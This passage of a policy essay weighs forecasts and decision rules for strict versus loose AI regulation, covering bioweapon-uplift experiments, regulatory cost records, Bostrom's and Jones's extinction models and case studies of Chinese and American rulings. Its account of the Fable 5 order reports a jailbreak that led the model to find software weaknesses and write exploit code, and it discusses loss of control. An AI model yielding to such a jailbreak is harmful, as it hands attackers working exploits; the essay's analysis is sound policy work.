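The opposite surprise came from a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit organisation. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in building a virus, and assigned them at random to use the internet alone or the internet and AI. Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete the three main tasks:

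| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all predictions | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The people who knew most about virology made the worst predictions, though the groups were too small to be sure they differed. These experts may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates varied less.

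Both surprises make sense if AI became good at answering questions about experiments sooner than expected, but this skill helped beginners in the lab less than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of such a gap between test scores and real effects. The experiment used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much the far stronger models of December 2026 would help. But it shows that people can test this part of the forecast, and that forecasters then change their minds a little.

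A component estimate is more useful when experiments can test its components. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, past cases and expert opinion to estimate what might happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding an average of 12,000 deaths a year. Those figures imply that such an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. A critic can challenge that number, or the number of graduates who would want to attack anyone, without rejecting the whole estimate. An experiment like Active Site's could help measure how many graduates could make the virus.

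### What rules were expected to cost

Opponents of strict rules also make predictions, usually that the rules will be expensive or that the danger is imaginary. Researchers have checked both kinds of prediction against what happened in older industries.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared what government agencies expected their rules to cost with later studies of the actual cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 of the 28 rules, which were mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety, and underestimated that of only three. A 1999 version of the paper, which gives more detail on 25 of the rules, counts a prediction as accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it or within the agency's own margin of error.

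| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

One reason the estimates proved too high is that companies found cheaper ways to comply. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s, companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. When American officials studied the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet produce one of the main substitutes commercially. A few years later, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning.

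The other main reason many rules cost less than expected is that they also did less than expected, as Harrington and colleagues point out. For example, steelmakers spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule about coke ovens, mainly because many of them didn't fully comply.

Later reviews by the same research institute, Resources for the Future, suggest that agencies exaggerate benefits too. *Presume Much*, an article from the free-market Cato Institute, reports that 10 of 22 rules achieved at least 25% less than predicted, six achieved more and six were about right. So even though costs are often lower than predicted, rules may not usually be a better deal than they seemed.

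The sample also has weaknesses. Harrington and colleagues searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for suggestions, but they could include a rule only if someone had studied its actual cost in detail. Agencies rarely do such studies, since no law requires them and the results may be embarrassing. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare among rules overall, and agencies had overestimated the costs of at least seven of those eight. For ordinary rules from the two main federal agencies, estimates of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high.

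Counting how many predictions were too high can also mislead. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), by an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, critically examines the usual claim that they do. Suppose that nine rules out of ten cost $70 million and the tenth costs $370 million, and that nobody can tell beforehand which will be the expensive one. The average is $100 million, so an agency that predicts $100 million for each rule makes no systematic error, even though it overestimates the cost of nine rules out of ten.

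The biggest limitation of these studies for AI is that they count only direct costs, such as buying and running equipment. They leave out investment that never happened and inventions that came late or not at all, which are the harms that critics of strict AI rules fear most. A government could reasonably use this record to doubt a company that says safety tests would bankrupt it, but the record gives little reason to doubt an economist who says the tests would delay a cure for a disease.

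### False alarms

Critics of precaution have compiled long lists of dangers that they say governments imagined. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 such cases from books, websites and interviews and checked each against current science in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and there was later "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk wasn't real.

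Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In about a third, the danger was real, and in another third, the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the real issue was that reducing one risk would increase another.

The best documented of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 American soldiers caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as experts knew, new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. By then there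 were reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner think that, given what people knew in 1976, it is far from obvious that the decision was wrong. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. A few members reportedly talked this over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long, but the committee never properly discussed it.

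The other false alarms were a health warning on the sweetener saccharin, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and long delays in approving radiation to kill germs in food. Saccharin causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people. Only the delays over food come close to what people fear from strict AI rules, that governments will hold back a useful technology for years.

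Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their evidence shows that many famous examples of overreaction are mislabeled, but it can't show how often precaution goes wrong. Their 88 cases are alleged false alarms, most of them supplied by a handful of authors. Researchers would have to check how many of a random sample of precautionary rules were needed to find the rate of false alarms, and search for false alarms and ignored warnings in the same way to compare the two. The European Environment Agency's earlier volume covered only ignored warnings. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit false alarms and received no suitable examples, but an invitation is much less thorough than a systematic search.

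The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm. Showing that something is harmless usually takes longer than showing that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. If the unsettled third of the cases prove harmless, the number of false alarms will rise from four to more than 30.

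A rule can also do more harm than good when the risk is real but small. Hansen and Tickner do not count the American slowdown in building nuclear plants as a false alarm, because reactors can have serious accidents, their waste is dangerous and high costs had already put off many buyers. Someone who thinks that burning coal instead killed far more people would still call the slowdown a mistake. Lists of false alarms also leave out inventions that a rule prevented, because nobody knows about them.

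### Predictions with a record

These studies suggest sorting predictions by how soon, if ever, people can find out whether they were right:

| Prediction | When people can check it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests | Within a few years | Usually too low |
| How much AI helps a novice do something dangerous | Within months, by experiment | Too high in the one trial |
| The direct cost of a rule | A few years after it starts, if someone studies it | Too high more often than too low |
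| The benefits of a rule | Later, and only with a good estimate of what would have happened anyway | Often too high |
| Inventions that a rule prevents | Rarely | A few disputed estimates |
| The chance of a major disaster under a given policy | After many decades, if the risk stays the same | None |
| The chance of human extinction | Never | None |

The strongest argument for strict rules depends on forecasts of extinction, and the strongest argument for loose ones depends on forecasts of cures that regulation would prevent. Both kinds of forecast are near the bottom of the table, and neither side has a record of getting them right. A minister who dismisses one side for lacking a track record has to dismiss the other as well.

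The predictions near the top can still help, because many of the large claims depend on them. An official who believes a new model could help terrorists can predict what novices should be able to do with it in a supervised laboratory. A company that expects a testing rule to ruin it can predict how many staff it will need and how many months each release will take. If either of them is badly wrong, the government has a reason to trust their other claims less, though the tournament suggests that accurate predictions justify less trust than people might hope.

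## Weighing the harms of strict rules against those of loose rules

Even a government with reliable forecasts would have to decide how much benefit to give up to reduce the risk of disaster. In the example of permissive P and restrictive R, R gives up 6 units of gain per decade to cut its chance of disaster from 10% to 2%. People who accept these numbers can still disagree about whether R made a good trade, because they weigh a likely gain against an unlikely catastrophe differently. They can also disagree about what the units should measure.

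### What each side fears

Critics of strict rules mostly fear losing the benefits of AI. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so more people would die if it were delayed.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies and countries, or continue in secret. If the pause exempted national security, research might shift to the military, where the public sees less of it and a small group could use it to seize power. Enforcing a pause might take so much state control that governments became more authoritarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have had no practice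 at living with weaker systems. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

Critics of loose rules fear accidents, misuse and loss of control. Bostrom shares some of these fears and mentions new biological weapons and swarms of autonomous drones. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that once AI automates AI research, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They add that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

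The two sides disagree about some of these predictions, particularly the one about work moving abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and could steal American methods. Weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This is plausible only while Chinese companies are behind and depend on copying.

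### Errors people can see

Medicines regulators have faced a similar choice for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a mistake by approving a bad drug or by keeping a good one off the market. According to FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the public treats the two mistakes differently. Newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug and tell their stories, but people who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". Officials therefore have a reason to be too strict.

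In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law and concluded that it had cut the number by more than half. He thought patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. Critics objected that new drugs had been getting rarer before 1962, so his result depends on how well he estimated what would have happened without the law.

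Drug regulators can also be too loose. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the harm that diseases do to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting an effective one, and then looked for the standard of proof with the lowest expected harm. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In a working version of the study, they found that the best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too loose for prostate cancer.

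An AI regulator could use the same method for tools that carry ordinary risks, such as software that reads X-rays. The method would be harder to use for the most advanced models, because a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patients who take it. There is also no trial that can measure the chance that people lose control of AI.

Like the people in the invisible graveyard, the people saved when a regulator blocks a deadly product can't be identified, and critics of the FDA mention them less often. The benefits and harms of a ban are therefore both hard to see, whereas many of those of a release eventually become visible. Where companies can release AI without approval, no official has to sign off on it, and politicians may be too lax rather than too strict, since voters seldom notice disasters that were prevented.

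| Predicted harm | Regime people blame | Can people see it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Cures and products that never arrive | Strict | Rarely, unless another country allows them |
| Development moving abroad | Strict | Yes, but companies' reasons for moving are open to dispute |
| Power concentrated in the military or the state | Strict | Often not, because of secrecy |
| Accidents | Loose | Usually, if someone has to report them |
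| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Loose | The attack, but not always AI's part in it |
| Loss of control | Loose | Possibly only when it is too late to act |

A country with strict rules can learn about some of its own losses by watching a neighbour with looser ones. If a medical AI system that it banned saves lives next door, the deaths caused by the ban become partly visible.

### Three rules for choosing

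Suppose a single government has to choose between P's policy and R's. The table shows what it would get from each policy in every possible situation. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in that situation.

| Situation | Result of P's policy | Result of R's policy | Regret with P's policy | Regret with R's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster under either policy | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
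| Disaster only under P's policy | −90 | 4 | 94 | 0 |
| Disaster under both | −90 | −96 | 0 | 6 |
| Disaster only under R's policy | 10 | −96 | 0 | 106 |

By expected value, R's policy is better (2 units against 0) unless P's risk is below 8%.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Although maximin is a cautious rule, it favors the permissive policy here, because the worst result is −90 under P's policy and −96 under R's. R's caution makes a disaster less likely but no less harmful, and R has smaller gains to offset the harm. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would favor P's policy even if P's disaster were nearly certain and R's had a one-in-a-million chance.

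*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If every disaster that could happen under R's policy would also happen under P's, the case in the last row of the table is impossible. R's largest regret is then 6 and P's is 94, so the restrictive policy is better. If that case is possible, R's largest regret rises to 106, and the permissive policy is better.

Someone who relies on minimax regret therefore has to ask whether strict rules could cause a disaster that loose rules would have avoided. For example, a country might ban the AI system that would have helped it stop a pandemic, or AI might leap ahead dangerously after a long pause. Such a disaster might be very unlikely, but minimax regret, like maximin, ignores probability, so even a remote possibility is enough to reverse the answer.

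### Does maximin justify regulation?

Tokson uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, to argue for regulating AI. He thinks governments should follow this rule when nobody can calculate a technology's risks and it has a nontrivial chance of causing a catastrophe. He concludes that they should regulate if doing so reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, without waiting for precise figures.

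The example shows a gap in this argument, because maximin still favours P even though R's rules cut the risk of disaster by four-fifths. Maximin favours a restriction only if it rules the disaster out or makes it less severe. If R's rules kept the harm from a disaster below 94 units, R's worst case would be better than P's. Tokson's argument therefore works better for rules that limit damage, such as requiring hospitals to be able to run without AI, than for rules that make accidents rarer, such as requiring tests before release. If the disaster is human extinction, the worst case is equally bad under both policies unless one of them removes the danger altogether.

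Tokson also accepts that regulation could be wrong if the benefits likely to be lost are greater than the harm it prevents. That is sensible, but it requires comparing how likely the harms and benefits are, which maximin rules out. His better argument rests on a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. A government that accepted that figure even roughly could justify strict rules by expected value, without maximin.

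The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) is more guarded. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he discusses cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. He understands why maximin is tempting in such cases, and thinks AI may be one of them. But he sees serious problems if removing the worst case would create large risks and costs of its own, or would eliminate large benefits, including unlikely "miracles". A rule that delays each new model by a few weeks for testing would probably avoid these problems, but a ban lasting decades probably wouldn't, because it could prevent a cure for ageing, which is the kind of miracle he has in mind.

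Taleb, Read and colleagues argue for much stronger precaution in *The Precautionary Principle*, which is mainly about genetically modified crops. They hold that if an action is suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and that those who want to act must supply the proof.

Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that both action and inaction carry risks, so a government that tried to take precautions against all of them would have to rule out both. Defenders of the strong precautionary principle can answer that it covers only severe, widespread harm, so a few lost products don't count. That answers most complaints about regulation, but not the risks Bostrom lists, which include war over an international agreement, totalitarian enforcement and a more explosive advance in AI later on. Nobody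 can be nearly certain that a worldwide ban would avoid all of these.

### Growth against extinction

Expected value avoids these difficulties, but it requires putting a value on every outcome. Two models show how much the answer depends on the values chosen. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate. Each year of use also brings a chance *δ* that everyone dies. People choose how many years' worth of AI to use. Using one more year's worth is worthwhile as long as

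δ × v ≤ g

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests a value of about $250,000 for a year of life, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6.

If the risk *δ* is 1%, another year brings an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so people should go ahead. If *δ* is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and experts' estimates differ by much more than the one percentage point between them.

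As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises and they should eventually stop even when *δ* is 1%. When they should stop depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, consumption can add only a limited amount of wellbeing, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

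Jones's second model has a single decision, to adopt AI or not, and a single risk of extinction if people adopt it. He also lets AI halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the largest risks worth accepting:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
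|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives justify far more risk. An extra year is still worth having after a century of life, and lower mortality is, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. So a government that expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods should be very cautious, while one that expects it to double lifespans could reasonably accept much more risk.

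Jones says his models are not meant to settle whether to shut AI down. They leave out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the work to include pauses. A 2025 correction to his code showed that pausing was the best choice under some assumptions.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's main subject is timing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His models take a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people alive today.

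He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

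so it does so for any risk below about 97%. The extra centuries produce most of this result. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Governments can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m₁* the death rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

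(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. If it cuts the risk by half each year, it pays to hold out for about 3%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at any risk below 69%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting waits:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
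|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop that system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely. He also lets researchers test the system during the pause and launch only when the results are good enough. Testing improved the expected result in all eight of his scenarios, sometimes by making the launch safer and sometimes by allowing an earlier one.

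The results can change sharply with the assumptions. Suppose the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it. In the simplest timing model, people should launch immediately. If they value each future year 3% less than the year before it, they should never launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

The assumed death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A constant rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population per year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, rather than at a steady rate starting immediately. With the actual death rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.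 The general argument still holds because people die during any delay, but the case for very short waits is weaker than the table suggests.

Readers who discussed the paper online objected more to the person-affecting view. One argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. A defender replied that governments care much more about living citizens than about people who may be born in the distant future, and that it is useful to work out what a view implies without endorsing it. The critic agreed that governments care less about future people, but thought very few politicians would be indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive died happy.

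Bostrom makes no policy recommendation based on the models. He stresses that nobody controls the timing of superintelligence, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### What a delay achieves

Supporters and critics of a restriction often argue about how much benefit it gives up without asking how much safety it provides. If R's policy still gave up 6 units of benefit but only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, its expected value would be 4 − 9 = −5. P's policy would then be better, because R's small reduction in risk would not make up for the lost benefit.

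Anthropic provided a recent example of how hard it is to slow AI down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

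The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time this would gain. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group and its colleagues have made similar estimates for stronger measures:

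| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days before doing so | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Capping the computing power used to make AI more capable at 15% | Runaway progress driven by AI research | About a year |

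The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Companies would lose little time because they could keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

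These forecasts come from a model of events that have never happened, and the group that built it wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. But even if the exact figures are wrong, a law that delays one stage of development may have little effect if companies can keep working on the others.

It would also be unfair to judge Anthropic's delay only by how much time it gained, since its main purpose was better security and alignment. The delay may have done little harm, too. About 425,000 people die in two and a half days, or one in 20,000 of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would on average save more people alive today than it lost if the extra safety work cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 20,000. Nobody has measured whether the work reduced the risk by that much.

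### Disagreements about facts and about values

Two people can learn what kind of disagreement they have by asking whether they would still disagree if they accepted the same forecasts. Amodei and the AI Futures Project might not. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he has written that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks learning to align superintelligence will take many years, and he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. Much of their dispute is about how hard alignment is, and evidence could change either side's mind.

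The reaction to Bostrom's paper is also partly a dispute about facts. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds it abhorrent to speed up AI development in present circumstances. He is worried for himself as well as for future generations, since he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Someone who considered only the interests of people alive today could share his view if they thought the danger was high and that waiting would reduce it quickly.

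No forecast can settle whether human extinction would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of humanity, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it would also end every family, culture and project that people hope will outlive them.

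The most important of these questions is how much weight to give future people. In the example of P and R, a disaster means a loss of 100 units, so it is worth giving up 6 units to cut the risk by more than 6 percentage points. Someone who counted the future generations lost in a disaster might put the loss at 1,000 units. The threshold would then fall to 0.6 points, and P's policy would have an expected value of −90, compared with −16 for R's.

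Caring about future people can also favour looser rules. When Jones gave the future more weight, the largest acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brought only infinite consumption (with *γ* at 2). But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the risk from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, though a few percent is still far below the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model.

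People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should wait less. Jones finds that poor people should accept more risk for growth than rich people. A poor country could therefore have good reasons to choose looser rules than a rich one, even if their governments agreed about every fact. But if its AI could cause a worldwide disaster, looser rules would also risk the lives of people in richer countries, who would have good reasons to refuse.

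## Three government decisions judged by each standard

Unlike P and R, real governments have to choose without knowing the odds. China did so in 2022 when it wrote rules on "deep synthesis", the United States in June 2026 when it issued an order that took two AI models offline, and the EU a month later when it postponed part of its AI Act. Only some of this is national alignment policy, but people made predictions about all three decisions, and some of those predictions can now be checked against what happened.

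### China's rules on deep synthesis

China's rules on "deep synthesis", the government's term for using AI to create or alter content, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They cover text as well as images, audio and video, according to *Regulators Target Deepfakes*, and they require providers to label what their systems produce. Chinese officials seem to have anticipated the chatbot boom.

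The drafting history makes this less impressive. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, consulted on a draft for a month from 28 January 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of that draft already includes the labels and the content controls. The regulator's web page for the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) shows that officials approved the final text on 3 November and posted it on 11 December, 11 days after ChatGPT's release.

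Officials were mostly worried about deception. Jiang, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the regulator feared online scams and that the rules were part of a wider campaign against rumours and disinformation. Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, also lists national security, citizens' rights and "Core Socialist Values" among the aims. The main criticism is that the rules came too early. With two years of hindsight, Neuillé (2025) argues in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* that ChatGPT made them inadequate within days and that even their name became obsolete, because everyone else began to talk about "generative AI".

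He is right that China soon needed more rules. Its measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, about seven months after the deep synthesis rules. But "obsolete" is too strong a word for the earlier rules. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* counts them among the foundations of Chinese AI regulation. In September 2025, four government departments extended the labelling duty, so AI-made content now needs a hidden label as well as a visible one.

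The timing that made China's November 2022 rules look prophetic was luck. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, Chinese officials would have written the same rules in the same month for the same reasons, but nobody would have credited them with foresight.

OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 in 2020 that a program could write passable prose, so anyone who worried about machine-made rumours could easily have seen that the rules should cover text. Officials apparently didn't foresee how many people would soon be using such programs, which is why they had to write new rules so quickly.

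By the foresight standard, the labelling rules were a sensible response to a known danger, and the regulators deserve no extra credit for the arrival of ChatGPT. But someone who objects to the state enforcing "Core Socialist Values" will object to the content controls however good the evidence was, because the dispute is about the aim.

China also looks good on the speed of its corrections, since it had new binding rules eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. But a government can keep adding rules without finding its mistakes, and Sun warns in *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* that writing separate rules for each use can leave blind spots when new uses appear before the rules for them. It would help to know whether officials found the gaps in their rules through complaints and incident reports, or only through headlines about ChatGPT.

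The results are harder to judge. Chinese regulators still run campaigns against the misuse of AI, so the rules have not ended the problem, but there might have been far more fraud without them. The rules may have slowed the industry, but they did not cripple it, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now build some of the world's most capable models. Even after four years, we can't judge the rules by the results standard without an estimate of how much fraud the labels prevented and how much they held companies back.

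### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either version. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

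In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause seems to have been a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

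Anthropic disagreed with nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Before the release, the government and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release.

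The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic was warned. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Politico, however, reported several calls between Dario Amodei and senior officials before the order.

The motive is also in doubt. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, a June column by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two explanations besides the jailbreak. Anthropic may have angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company, or the order may have been part of Anthropic's ongoing dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. The letter doesn't settle the question. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence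 users from particular countries but applied to foreigners from every country, and it didn't explain what those users could do with the models.

### What happened after the order

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were back online the next day, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a fragile truce between the company and the government.

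By then Anthropic had repeated Amazon's experiment on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more programmers who are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic adds that the government's testers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Most of this evidence comes from a company with a strong incentive to play down the danger, but outsiders can check the claim about other models because several of them are on the market.

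In June, Anthropic predicted that nearly all new releases would stop if the government held every company to the same standard. Releases have continued, but the government doesn't seem to have used that standard again, so the prediction is untested. The same month, more than 100 security experts warned that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them because defenders would lose a useful tool, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). A three-week suspension was probably too short to show whether they were right.

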